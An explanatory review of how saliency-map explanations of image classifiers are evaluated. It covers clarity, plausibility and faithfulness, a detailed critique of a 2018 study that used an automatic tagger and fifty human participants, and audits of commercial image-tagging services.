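# Evaluating visual explanations of image classifiers with automatic tagging and human user studies

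## Saliency maps, tags and what it means for an explanation to be clear

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class in a fixed list, such as "husky", "wolf" or "chain saw". Most classifiers are neural networks with millions of internal numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing from those numbers about why one class scored higher than another. Explanation methods try to show why. A popular kind for images is the saliency map, an overlay or mask marking the regions that, according to the method, mattered to the classifier's output. Researchers have used two main tests of whether such maps have a clear meaning. One is to give the images to an automatic image tagger, software that lists words for what an image shows, and check whether the words agree. The other is to show the maps to people and record what they name, expect or predict.

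### From class scores to a map

Many classifiers end with a step called softmax, which scales the scores so that they sum to one, and the class with the largest score becomes the prediction. Others score each class separately, which suits photographs with several objects. Either way, a saliency map can be drawn for each class. In an example from *RISE* (2018), one photograph gets 100% for "bird" and 39% for "person", and the method draws a map for each.

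The most direct way to make a map is perturbation: change part of the picture and watch the score. If blurring a patch makes the "truck" score collapse, the classifier was using something in that patch. If the score stays put, it probably wasn't, or the same evidence was available elsewhere in the picture. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, turned this into a search for the smallest blur that does the damage. Their mask $m$ gives every pixel a number between 0 (blur it fully) and 1 (leave it alone), and the search minimises

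$$\lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

The first term grows with the amount of blurring. The second is the score for class $c$ on the blurred picture $\Phi(x_0; m)$, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

An older method highlighted the back bumper in one photograph of a truck. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box around the bumper, the "truck" score rose from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box based on their own mask lowered it sharply. They designed their mask to do well on this test, so its success is weaker evidence than the older method's failure. In a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", their mask highlighted a spoon rather than the jar of sauce, and blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more. They guessed that the training photographs for that class contained more spoons than jars.

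Perturbation maps depend on how the method removes parts of the image. Without constraints, the search above tends to find odd patterns that disrupt the network, such as fine swirls along the rim of a cup, and Fong and Vedaldi had to force their masks to be smooth to avoid this. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which cuts the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random combinations of them, and fits a simple linear model that predicts the score from the patches that remain. The map highlights patches with large positive weights. *LIMEtree* (2020) re-examines LIME on a photograph of a husky and points out that replacing patches of snow with their average colour produces an off-white mosaic that still looks like snow. Blacking patches out instead gave a different map.

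Other methods use the network's internals. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) measures how strongly the class score responds to each feature map (a grid recording where in the picture a learned pattern occurs) in the last convolutional layer. It then uses those responses as weights and adds up the weighted maps into a coarse heatmap.

### The map gives a place, the viewer gives it a name

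A saliency map contains no words, so someone has to look at the coloured area and decide what is there. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, show a correctly labelled photograph of a train in which the map highlights lines on the ground below the train. They suggest, only as "a possible interpretation", that the network has learned to recognise trains by their rails. In a second photograph, which the network wrongly labelled "train", the map highlights something that resembles a rail. This fits their interpretation, but it would fit equally well if the network had learned to recognise trains by long straight edges.

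The difficulty is clearest when a classifier makes a mistake. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) examines a picture of an astronaut on the moon that a network had classified as a shovel. An ordinary heatmap marked a region but didn't explain the error. The paper's method breaks the network's internal activity into recurring patterns and collects image crops that show each one. It found two patterns behind the decision, which the researchers labelled "dirt" and "ski pants", which people wear to shovel snow off a driveway. This accounts for the error much better, though the labels are still the researchers' interpretation of the crops.

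Maps for different classes can also be nearly the same. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows almost identical maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on one photograph of a dog. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) reports that heatmaps for birds usually highlight the head or upper body whatever the species, so the viewer has to guess whether the classifier relied on colour, texture or shape. The right name for a region also depends on which classes are being compared. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, note that fur texture may explain why a dog is a husky and not a shih-tzu, but be irrelevant to why it is a dog and not a cat.

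### Clear, plausible and faithful

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. When it misclassified one husky in the snow as a wolf, the LIME map highlighted the snow.

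People can judge that map in three separate respects. Semantic clarity is how consistently independent viewers give the highlighted content the same specific name, and here most would say "snow". Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the classifier used. This map is faithful, since the training photographs left little doubt about the classifier's rule. Plausibility is how well the map matches what people expect or find convincing, and here the map does badly, because people expect a wolf to be recognised by its muzzle, ears or coat. If another method had highlighted the animal's face for the same classifier, viewers would agree on the name and find the explanation sensible, but it would be false because the classifier relies on the snow.

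| Region highlighted for "wolf" | Clear? | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snow | Yes | No | Yes |
| The animal's face | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scattered pale fragments near the bottom edge | No | No | Possibly |

The last row is there because the classifier also reacted to light backgrounds that were not snow. A map of pale fragments might match the classifier's behaviour more closely than a neat outline of a snowdrift, but viewers would have no agreed word for the fragments. "Snow" describes the highlighted snowdrift well but only approximates the rule the classifier follows.

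Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without maps and then with them. The number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. An implausible map can therefore be useful, because it can reveal a flaw in the classifier. However, no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without maps, so a second look may account for some of the change.

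The terms come partly from research on language. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction that someone will reoffend. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. The wolf classifier is an exception only because its makers planted the rule. Nobody knows the true reasoning of an ordinary classifier in advance. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather have researchers measure how faithful a method is than look for a perfectly faithful one.

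Clear but misleading maps also occur in practice. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs: one with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, one with the watermark on half of each, and one with no watermark. The first set of networks exploited the watermark, as their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) once the watermark stopped tracking the class. But five popular saliency methods highlighted the watermark for all three sets of networks. Whether the test picture contained the watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave that area, while whether the watermark had been a useful cue in training explained at most 3%.

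Some of those highlights may be faithful. As Clark and colleagues acknowledge, a network can use an uninformative watermark in order to discount it. The watermark also had some effect on the networks trained without watermarks, which did slightly worse when watermarks appeared on half the test pictures (0.87 against 0.90). Still, a viewer who took the highlight to mean "this network treats the watermark as a sign of a dog" would be right about one set of networks and wrong about the other two.

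Developers can also train a network to have plausible maps. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted items of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually indicated the class. Training that pushed the maps towards the clothing raised the share of importance falling there by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with the shortcut scrambled by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures showing only the clothing improved accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points, but improved the maps less. Conversely, Dembinsky and colleagues observe that an uncorrected network's maps can be highly faithful precisely because they highlight the coloured square.

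### Measuring agreement

Taggers and human participants are both measuring instruments, so they can be judged on reliability, which is whether their readings are consistent, and validity, which is whether those readings measure what they are meant to measure. A tagger that returned "dog" for every photograph of a dog would be perfectly reliable but could not show whether a map had picked out the ear or the nose. Similarly, fifty people might all call a region "head" when the classifier was responding to the colour red. Their agreement would be valid evidence of semantic clarity, but it would not show that the explanation was faithful to the classifier.

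When the readings are lists of words, a common measure of disagreement is the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the number of tags two sets share divided by the number of distinct tags in both:

$$d(A, B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The tag sets {car, wheel, road} and {automobile, wheel, road} share two tags and contain four distinct ones, so the distance between them is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. If "car" and "automobile" count as one word, the sets are identical and the distance falls to 0, a change of half the possible range. Godi, Carletti and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Deep Architectures by Visual Summaries*, merged synonyms with WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, before averaging the distance over all pairs of images in a group. They applied the same measure to words that people supplied.

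The distance does not reflect how close two different tags are in meaning, so {beak} is 1 away from both {head} and {lorry}. It also does not measure how specific the tags are. If every viewer writes "bird", the distance is 0 even though nobody has said which part of the bird the map marks. Nor does it correct for chance agreement. Photographs of one class will share many tags whether or not the maps have anything in common, so a low distance means little until someone compares it with the distance for randomly chosen images of that class.

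Cohen's kappa has an allowance for luck built in. It applies when two raters sort the same items into fixed categories, and it compares their observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two people look at 100 highlighted regions and mark each as "head" or "not head". Each says "head" half the time, so by chance they would agree on half the regions. If they agree on 80, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

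Chance agreement depends on how often each answer occurs, so the same raw agreement can give very different kappas. If both people say "head" for 90 of the 100 regions, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the same 80 agreements now give a kappa of about −0.11. For one item in *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters agreed 97% of the time, but kappa (in a version for more than two raters) was only 0.027 because nearly all the answers were the same. The usual verbal labels don't help much, because *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells* calls a kappa of 0.6 "substantial" while *Medical Diagnostic Tests* calls it "moderate". It is safer to report raw agreement, kappa and the spread of answers together.

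### What each kind of study can answer

Studies with automatic taggers test whether the images used to produce a set of saliency maps share content that software can name. Godi and colleagues did this for visual summaries, which are groups of highlighted regions that show the same object part, taken from many images of one class. Vision-language models, which can answer written questions about an image in words, can do the same job or stand in for human raters. With either tool, the results can be trusted only as far as the tool is reliable and valid.

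The most direct way to measure semantic clarity is to have people name a highlighted region or pick its name from a fixed set of answers (a forced choice). To measure plausibility, researchers instead ask people to rate the maps, or compare the maps with regions that people marked as the ones they would have expected.

In forward simulation, participants predict what the classifier will output, and in related tasks they try to spot its faults. These experiments show whether an explanation is useful, but a useful explanation can still misrepresent how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with it because they would trust the nicer-looking explanations, but they would learn nothing true about how it reached any answer. To find out whether a map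 is faithful, researchers have to experiment on the classifier, either by altering the regions the map marks or by building a known rule into it, as with the wolves and the snow.

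## A 2018 study with an image tagger and fifty people

A saliency map explains only one photograph, so to learn how a network recognises robins in general, a user would have to look through dozens of maps and work out what they have in common. In 2018 Godi and colleagues, at the universities of Verona and Barcelona, automated that step. Their method gathers highlighted regions from many photographs of a class and sorts them into visual summaries, so that robin heads end up in one group and robin legs in another. They tested whether the regions in each group shared a meaning, using an automatic tagger and a study with fifty people.

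The researchers concluded that the summaries clearly communicate what a network has exploited in a class. This claims both that the summaries are semantically clear and that they are faithful to the network. The responses of the fifty people give some support to the claim of clarity, but neither test provides much evidence about faithfulness, because the classifier influences only the first stage of the method.

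### Masks with hard edges

That stage adapts the blurring search of Fong and Vedaldi. For a photograph $x$ of class $c$, it looks for the mask $m$ that minimises

$$f_c(\Phi(x;m)) + \lambda_1 \lVert 1-m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta + \lambda_3 \sum_u |1-m(u)|\,m(u)$$

where $u$ runs over the pixels. The first term is the class score after blurring and the second is the amount of blurring, as in the original search. The third adds up the differences between neighbouring mask pixels, each raised to the power β = 3, which discourages speckled masks. Fong and Vedaldi used this term too. The fourth is new. For a single pixel it equals m(1 − m), which is zero when the pixel is fully blurred or untouched and largest when it is halfway between. It pushes every pixel to one extreme or the other, so the soft heatmap becomes a cut-out with a definite outline.

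For the first 300 steps, the weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ are 0.01, 0.0001 and 0, which gives a rough mask. For the next 150, λ₂ rises to 1 and λ₃ to 2. The third term then favors gradual edges, because cubing makes the penalty for many small steps lower than for one large one, while the fourth term favors abrupt edges. An edge that climbs from 0 to 1 in ten equal steps adds only 0.01 to the third term, compared with 1 for an abrupt edge. But its nine in-between pixels add 3.3 to the fourth term, where an abrupt edge adds nothing, so hard outlines have the lower total penalty.

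The formula could mislead anyone trying to reproduce the work, because Godi and colleagues describe high mask values as the salient, blurred ones, but the formula makes sense only if 1 means that a pixel is left unchanged. Under their description, blurring the whole picture would minimize the second term and more or less minimize the first, which leaves nothing to search for. The mix-up seems to go back to Fong and Vedaldi, whose printed formula for blurring uses the opposite convention from their formulas for greying pixels out or adding noise.

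Godi and colleagues blurred the masked areas of each photograph and measured how far the score for the correct class fell. The average drop was 99.96% with their masks and 99.74% with Fong and Vedaldi's smooth ones. When they trimmed the smooth masks to hard-edged shapes the same size as their own, the drop was 97.70%. The classifications clearly depended on something in the masked areas. But blurring an entire photograph would also produce a drop close to 100%, and Godi and colleagues don't report how much of each picture the masks cover.

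The test also used the same kind of blur that the search had optimised the masks for. Fong and Vedaldi tried to keep their mask from relying on quirks of the network by shifting it at random by a few pixels during the search and building it from a coarse grid. They also showed, on 5,000 photographs, that simplified versions of their masks still suppressed the score when grey or noise replaced the blur. The 2018 formula includes neither the shifts nor the coarse grid, and the paper has no test with grey or noise.

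### Sorting the parts into groups

Each mask usually contains several regions of connected pixels. A region might cover a bird's head and breast together, so the method has to divide it into parts before comparing them with parts of other birds. Godi and colleagues did this with an existing program that proposes boxes likely to contain an object or a piece of one. They ran it on whole photographs, not just the highlighted regions, to keep the surrounding context.

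The next step compares boxes between every pair of photographs in the class. Ham, Cho and colleagues (2015), in *Proposal Flow*, had designed a score for exactly this purpose:

$$\text{score}(r, r') = A(r, r') \times G(r, r')$$

Here $r$ and $r'$ are boxes in the two photographs. $A$ measures how similar their contents look, and $G$ measures whether their positions and sizes fit with the other matches between the photographs. The best version of the method gives a box a high score if it has moved in roughly the same way as the boxes that overlap it. For example, if the beak and the eye are both further left in the second photograph, the head should be too. In one pair of photographs that Ham and colleagues use as an illustration, matching by appearance alone gave 16 correct matches, and adding this local check gave 38.

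The method puts all the scores for a class into one large table before it uses the saliency masks. It then keeps the boxes that overlap a highlighted region by more than 75%, and where two of these boxes overlap each other and are similar in size, it drops one. It groups the remaining boxes with affinity propagation, a clustering algorithm that picks some items as exemplars and assigns every other item to one of them. For each pair of items, the algorithm repeatedly updates two numbers until the groups stop changing. The first measures how well one item would serve as the other's exemplar compared with the alternatives, and the second measures how much support that item has as an exemplar from all the other items. Users don't have to choose the number of groups in advance, but one setting affects it by controlling how readily an item becomes an exemplar.

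Godi and colleagues found that the matching sometimes gave wrongly high scores to cars facing opposite ways and to animals in very different poses, so their last step was to remove bad groups. For every pair in a group, they computed structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure that compares the patterns of light and dark in two images. They discarded the group if its median fell below 90% of the median for the whole class. In the remaining groups, the viewer sees the matched part in red, surrounded by the highlighted region it came from.

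The classifier determines which boxes are eligible, through the masks, but the boxes' appearance and position determine how they are grouped. Beaks form a group because they look alike and sit in similar places on birds, whether or not the classifier treats the beak as a unit.

### Eight nouns per photograph

The experiments used 18 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers commonly use to train and test classifiers. Most of the classes come in pairs with related meanings, such as robin and bald eagle, oboe and saxophone, or pick-up and police van, and six are items of clothing. For AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, the method produced 90 summaries, or five per class on average. A summary contained about 32 photographs.

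The tagger was commercial. Godi and colleagues cite Kadrev, Kostadinov and Ruskov (2016), *Expansion of a CNN-based image classifier's scope using transfer learning and k-NN*, a paper by staff of Imagga, which sells automatic tagging. The tagger assigned eight nouns to each photograph. After merging synonyms with WordNet, the researchers had about 28 different tags in a typical comparison. They averaged the Jaccard distance over the pairs of photographs in each summary, then over all the summaries of the class. They did the same with random sets of photographs from that class for comparison.

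If two photographs have eight distinct tags each and share $k$ of them, the lists together contain 16 − $k$ different tags, and the distance is 1 − $k$/(16 − $k$).

| Tags shared, out of eight each | Jaccard distance |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0 |

Two photographs that share half their tags are thus two thirds of the way to the maximum distance. Going from seven shared tags to eight lowers the distance about twice as much as going from four to five. Two lists of eight tags drawn at random from 28 would be about 0.83 apart. Randomly chosen photographs of robins should be much closer than that, since most of them will get the tags "bird" and "animal".

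On average, photographs within a summary were closer together than the random ones. The paper presents the distances in a bar chart with no significance test, so it is hard to say how large or reliable the difference is. A bigger problem is that its cause is uncertain.

### The tagger never saw the parts

The tagger could process only entire photographs, as Godi and colleagues acknowledge, so it had no information about which part was in red. The same photograph can supply a head to one summary and a wing to another, and both summaries then get the same eight tags from it. Results based on these tags can't show that the first summary means "head" and the second "wing".

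Tagging can show that the photographs in a summary resemble each other as whole pictures, but they may do so for mundane reasons. A dog's nose is easiest to match between close-ups, and its legs are easiest to match between full-length outdoor shots. The tagger might then return "portrait" for most of the nose photographs and "grass" for most of the leg photographs. Both groups would have more consistent tags than a random mixture of the two, even if the network had never used noses or legs.

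Backgrounds change what taggers return. Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2020), in *To “See” is to Stereotype*, placed pictures of the same people on different backgrounds and sent them to five commercial taggers. Adding a background made three of the five worse at inferring the person's gender. Barlas and colleagues also note that such services do not disclose the full set of tags they can return. A researcher therefore can't tell whether a tagger failed to detect a mudguard or has no tag for one.

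One remedy is to tag only the red part of each photograph, with the rest cropped away or greyed out, and compare the tags with those for crops of the same size from elsewhere in the same photographs. If tags agree more across a summary's red crops than across the other crops, pose and background can't be the explanation. Small crops might confuse Imagga, which was built for ordinary photographs, but this would affect both sets of crops.

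Another method does not use a tagger. To test whether their masks favoured animals' faces over their feet, Fong and Vedaldi used 3,558 photographs in which people had already marked the positions of eyes and feet. They averaged the mask values in a small window around each mark. The eyes mattered more than the feet in all 76 animal classes, but the ratio varied from 3.82 for tigers to only 1.07 for bison, where 1 would mean no difference. This method measures where in the picture the highlight falls, but it works only for parts that someone has marked beforehand, so it could not have discovered an unexpected one.

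### Similar pictures get similar tags anyway

The second difficulty comes from the clustering, and cropping would not remove it. The method groups boxes that look alike, then discards the groups whose members don't look alike enough. The random sets went through neither step. Since a tagger responds to how pictures look, photographs selected for resemblance should share more tags than photographs selected at random, even if the classifier is useless.

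To find out whether the classifier contributes anything, the researchers could have repeated the matching, clustering and discarding with masks unrelated to how it classified each photograph. They could, for example, shuffle the masks among the photographs of a class or take masks from an untrained network. If the resulting groups had tag distances as low as the real ones, the matching would explain the original result. If the real groups had clearly lower distances, the masks would explain part of it.

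A shuffled mask would often land on the background, so this comparison is a little too easy a test of the real masks. A stricter test would compare them with masks of the same size placed at random on the object. The real masks might well do no better than these, because random patches of robins also contain heads and wings, and the clustering would group those just as neatly.

*Less is More* (2024) describes a method that also clusters highlighted regions within a class, but first translates each highlight back into the activity of the network's neurons and compares the photographs by that activity. Two regions can therefore be grouped because the network processes them in the same way. The method also scores each cluster by how well its highlighted areas overlap with features that experts have defined for the class. This check is much more specific than whole-photograph tags because it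 depends on where the highlight is. Agreement with experts is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but a network may rely on features that no expert would list.

### Fifty people name the parts

Because the tagger could not process the parts, Godi and colleagues hired 50 people, 35 men and 15 women, with an average age of 33. Each person looked at all the regions and red parts in a summary and wrote one or more nouns for it. The researchers computed the Jaccard distance between every pair of people, averaged it over the summaries of a class, and named each summary after its most frequent noun.

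The class averages ran from 0.01 to 0.68, with a mean of about 0.28. A selection gives the flavour:

| Class | Distance between people | Most frequent noun for each summary |
|---|---|---|
| Oboe | 0.01 | body, buttons |
| Jeans | 0.01 | crotch, pocket, legs, waistband |
| Robin | 0.12 | head, body, legs, wings, tail |
| Cowboy hat | 0.32 | ear, face, chin |
| Football helmet | 0.48 | front grids, logo, side, people |
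| Steam locomotive | 0.56 | chimney, front train, wheels, engine, side, window |
| Saxophone | 0.68 | body, buttons, bell |

These numbers are not comparable with the tagger's, so a lower figure for people does not mean that they are the better instrument. The tagger's distance measures how much its labels vary across different photographs, each of which had to have eight tags. The people's distance measures how much different viewers' answers vary for the same summary, and viewers could stop after one word.

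Still, this is the most persuasive part of the study. Although the fifty people could write anything, they mostly wrote similar things, and many of their words ("beak", "windshield", "waistband") name a definite part. Godi and colleagues rightly point out that many of these words are more specific than the tagger's. Others are vague. People gave "train" for one summary of a bullet train, "vehicle" for one of a police van, and "side" or "front" for several others. The Jaccard distance does not penalise this vagueness.

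Some of the agreement is almost implausibly high. Fifty people make 1,225 pairs. If everyone writes a single word and one person dissents, 49 pairs disagree completely, which gives an average distance of 0.04 for that summary. Oboe had two summaries, so one dissenter in one of them would put the class at 0.02, twice the reported figure. Practically everybody therefore wrote the same thing, even though English speakers normally call the "buttons" of an oboe its keys. Perhaps the participants shared another language and the researchers translated their answers. One summary of a police van is named "capote", an Italian and French word for a folding car roof. The researchers may also have merged synonyms before comparing answers, as they had done for the tagger. The paper doesn't report either step, and either could lower the distances considerably.

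The oboe's result seems even stranger when compared with the saxophone's. The saxophone's three summaries have an average distance of 0.68, or about 2.04 in total. No distance can exceed 1, so even if nobody agreed about the bell, "body" and "buttons" must average at least 0.52. Yet the same two words produced near-perfect agreement for the oboe, a fairly similar instrument. Whatever the cause, a class average isn't a simple measure of how easy a part is to name.

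The experiment mainly lacks a baseline. In the final version of the paper, people saw only the real summaries. They might have agreed just as well on groups of boxes taken at random from robin images and sorted by the same matching procedure, since a collection of bird heads is easy to name wherever it comes from. The shuffled-mask groups described above would also be a suitable comparison here, provided that participants didn't know which groups were which. Applying the same clustering to a rival explanation method would show whether these masks have any advantage.

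In an earlier version of the paper, Godi and colleagues did make a limited comparison by also having people describe Fong and Vedaldi's separate maps for the same classes, without any grouping. (The University of Verona also lists the work as Carletti, Godi and colleagues (2018), *Understanding Deep Architectures by Interpretable Visual Summaries*.) The separate maps led to more tags, but most of the extra ones were words that only one participant used. The task also took about 34.5 minutes, against about 10 with the summaries. This is decent evidence that summaries save people effort and help them settle on common words, but people should be expected to agree more once a program has sorted the material and marked the common part in red. The comparison doesn't test whether the sorted parts matter to the network.

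That version had no tagger test, and its conclusion listed automatic tagging as a gap to fill. It also warned that words can mislead, since a viewer may immediately see the difference between two styles of clothing but struggle to describe it. This warning applies to both tests, because low agreement on a summary may mean that the group is incoherent or just that its contents have no everyday name.

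### Do better networks have more summaries?

Godi and colleagues also counted summaries for four networks and set the counts beside each network's accuracy on ImageNet.

| Network | Accuracy | Mean summaries per class |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 57.1% | 5 |
| VGG16 | 72.4% | 5.5 |
| GoogleNet | 74.5% | 6 |
| ResNet50 | 76.2% | 6.33 |

The order is the same in both columns, so they conclude that how well a network classifies is related to how many distinctive patterns it can recognise. For pick-ups, they found six summaries with AlexNet and nine with GoogleNet.

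Four networks are far too few to establish this relation. The correlation is 0.90, but with four points the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.45 to almost 1, which includes zero. Four items in random order match a given ranking one time in 24. The networks also differ in depth, size and design, any of which could change how fragmented the masks are. More fragments could produce more groups even if the network doesn't recognize more parts. The counts may also be unstable. Godi and colleagues reported an average of seven summaries for GoogleNet in the earlier version and six in the final paper. The classes or settings may have changed in between, but the difference is as large as the gap between AlexNet and GoogleNet.

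A better test would be to train one network, save copies at many stages from poor to good, and count the summaries for each copy using the same photographs and settings. This would vary accuracy while keeping the architecture fixed. One could also check, without new training, whether a given network is more accurate on those of the 18 classes where it has more summaries.

The paper's last experiment used the summaries to improve AlexNet. For each summary, the researchers trained a small linear classifier to separate its photographs from all others, then combined these classifiers' scores with the network's own. They report that accuracy over all 1,000 ImageNet classes rose by 1.08%. *Saliency-based approaches for multidimensional explainability of deep networks* (Carletti, 2020), a doctoral thesis by one of the team, also presents this as a use for visual summaries.

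The size of the gain is puzzling. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, so the 18 classes account for 900 out of 50,000. If 1.08% means percentage points, the method corrected a net 540 photographs, but at its average accuracy AlexNet would have got only about 390 of the 900 wrong. The rest of the corrections could be photographs of other classes that AlexNet had mistaken for one of the 18, though there would have to be many of them. If the figure is relative to the original accuracy, the gain is about 310 photographs, which is still large. The paper also doesn't state whether the photographs used in the summaries were kept out of the accuracy test. Extra classifiers trained on any sensible subdivision of a class might also help. Training them on random subdivisions of the same photographs would show whether the summaries contributed to the gain.

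### Faces under the cowboy hats

The study's most useful results may be the summary names that don't fit their class. The three summaries for "cowboy hat" are ear, face and chin. Those for "miniskirt" include face, head and leg as well as waistband. One of the football helmet summaries is "people", and one for bullet trains is "rails". According to the earlier version, cowboy hat and miniskirt are among the classes with lower accuracy, and their summaries focus on the person instead of the garment. As with the wolves and the snow, an implausible explanation may have exposed a real weakness. If a network recognises cowboy hats by the faces beneath them, it should do badly on a hat that no one is wearing.

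The method could also have produced these names without any such weakness. Suppose a mask covers a hat and the face below it, and only the hat affects the score. Faces look similar across photographs and always have the same layout, whereas hats differ in colour, shape and angle. The matching step might then group the faces but not the hats. People would correctly name the face marked in red, even though the classifier had relied on the hat.

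Godi and colleagues measured the 99.96% drop by blurring whole masks, not individual parts, so it doesn't apply to any single summary. Their introduction suggests that if AlexNet systematically relies on a golden retriever's nose, eye and mouth, removing one of them will probably make it fail, but the paper doesn't test this. A test would not be hard to do, because the summaries already locate the part in each photograph and the fifty people have named it. For the cowboy hats, someone could blur only the face, then only the hat, and compare the two scores.

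## How reliable automatic image taggers are

Godi and colleagues measured coherence with nouns from a commercial tagger, so any mistakes in the nouns carried over into their distances. Several research groups have audited such taggers, including Imagga's, by comparing their tags with human labels, with rival services' tags, and with the same service's tags a few years later. The individual scores are now out of date because the companies keep changing their services. The kinds of error still matter, since they can raise or lower a coherence score.

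### Accuracy against human labels

Kubany, Ben Ishay and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of State-of-the-Art Deep Learning APIs for Image Multi-Label Classification*, tested 13 systems, six of them commercial services and the rest freely available networks. They used 1,000 photographs from Visual Genome, a collection in which people have labelled everyday scenes in great detail, and 1,000 from Open Images, a collection published by Google. One of their measures was precision, the share of a system's tags that also appear on the human list. These are some of the results for each system's five most confident tags on Visual Genome:

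| System | Precision, exact words | Precision, similar words also count |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.248 | 0.396 |
| IBM | 0.161 | 0.336 |
| Imagga | 0.158 | 0.352 |
| Google | 0.114 | 0.348 |
| InceptionResNet-v2 (free) | 0.063 | 0.411 |

The exact-match scores understate how accurate the taggers are, so Imagga's 0.158 doesn't mean that 84% of its tags were wrong. For one street scene, people had listed 25 things, from "chin" to "tree trunk". The service Clarifai returned "city", "vehicle", "people", "road" and "street". Only "street" counted as correct; "vehicle" and "people" did not, even though the human list included a car and a man.

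The more generous scores, by contrast, can be too lenient, because they accept any tag whose meaning is close enough to a word on the human list. A program judges closeness by how people use the words in text. For the same street, a free network called MobileNet-v2 scored 0.6 with "parking meter", "rickshaw", "police van", "taxi" and "crutch". The human list includes a parking meter and a car, but no rickshaw, police van or crutch. Microsoft also scored 0.6, with "outdoor", "building", "street", "road" and "sidewalk".

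InceptionResNet-v2 scored far below the commercial services on exact words but above them all when similar words counted. It returned about two synonyms for each object, which may have helped by giving it more chances of a match. A network's training vocabulary also has a large effect. ResNet50 scored 0.054 on exact words after training on ImageNet, and 0.235 after training on COCO, another collection of labelled photographs. The Visual Genome pictures also belong to COCO, so the second version had probably trained on some of the test pictures. Still, a low score can simply mean that the tagger and the human labellers use different words.

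### Agreement between services and over time

Human labels are expensive, so some researchers have compared the services with each other. Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019), in *Losing Confidence in Quality*, repeatedly sent the same photographs to Amazon, Google and Microsoft over 11 months. All three services gave the same top tag for only 4.68% of 5,000 public photographs and 2.73% of 1,650 personal ones. Any two of them agreed on 11% to 21%. Only identical words counted as agreement, and different tags are not necessarily errors. The top tags for one picture were "carrot", "indoor" and "spoon", which could all be right.

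Berg and Nelimarkka (2023), in *Do you see what I see?*, gave the same three services eight collections of images, ranging from news photographs to Reddit memes. To allow for different wording, they scored how close the tags were in meaning, so that "cat" and "tiger" would count as partial agreement. Their plain-language summary, *Is the World Different Depending on Whose AI Is Looking at It?*, reports that the services still differed significantly, for both amateur and professional pictures. Berg (2024), in *Commercial image recognition representing religion*, reports that the collections totaled 26,230 images and that Microsoft's tags were closer to Amazon's and to Google's than those two were to each other.

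Such differences can change a study's conclusions. *In the AI of the beholder* describes an attempt to group 45 outdoor sites in Haifa by the tags on about 10,000 photographs. The grouping depended considerably on which of three services supplied the tags, especially for sites with fewer than 80 photographs. A visual summary in the 2018 study had only about 32 photographs, so its coherence score could easily also depend on the choice of tagger.

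Berg and Nelimarkka suggest two ways to handle differences between tagging services. Researchers can use several services and keep only the tags that roughly match, or keep all the tags and treat the services as different perspectives. For a coherence test, the first option would remove the quirks of any single service, but not mistakes that the services share. It would also tend to remove rare, specific tags like "mudguard", which are the most useful for telling parts apart.

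A service's tags for the same image can also change over time. During Cummaudo and colleagues' study, one of the three services changed its top tag for 16.19% of the personal photographs and 5.85% of the public ones. Two services suddenly changed their use of capital letters. A program that treats "Dog" and "dog" as different words would assign the maximum distance to tag lists that differ only in capitalization.

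The changes are larger over longer periods. *Shifting Our Awareness, Taking Back Tags* (Barlas, Krahn and colleagues, 2022) compared the tags five services gave 597 portraits in August 2021 with tags for the same portraits from October 2018. A sixth service, IBM's, was about to close. Amazon used 32 different tags in 2018 and 46 in 2021, dropping 10 and adding 24. Google had dropped all words for gender, as it had announced, but it had also dropped "person", the word it had said it would use instead. Imagga changed less, dropping 7 tags and adding 10.

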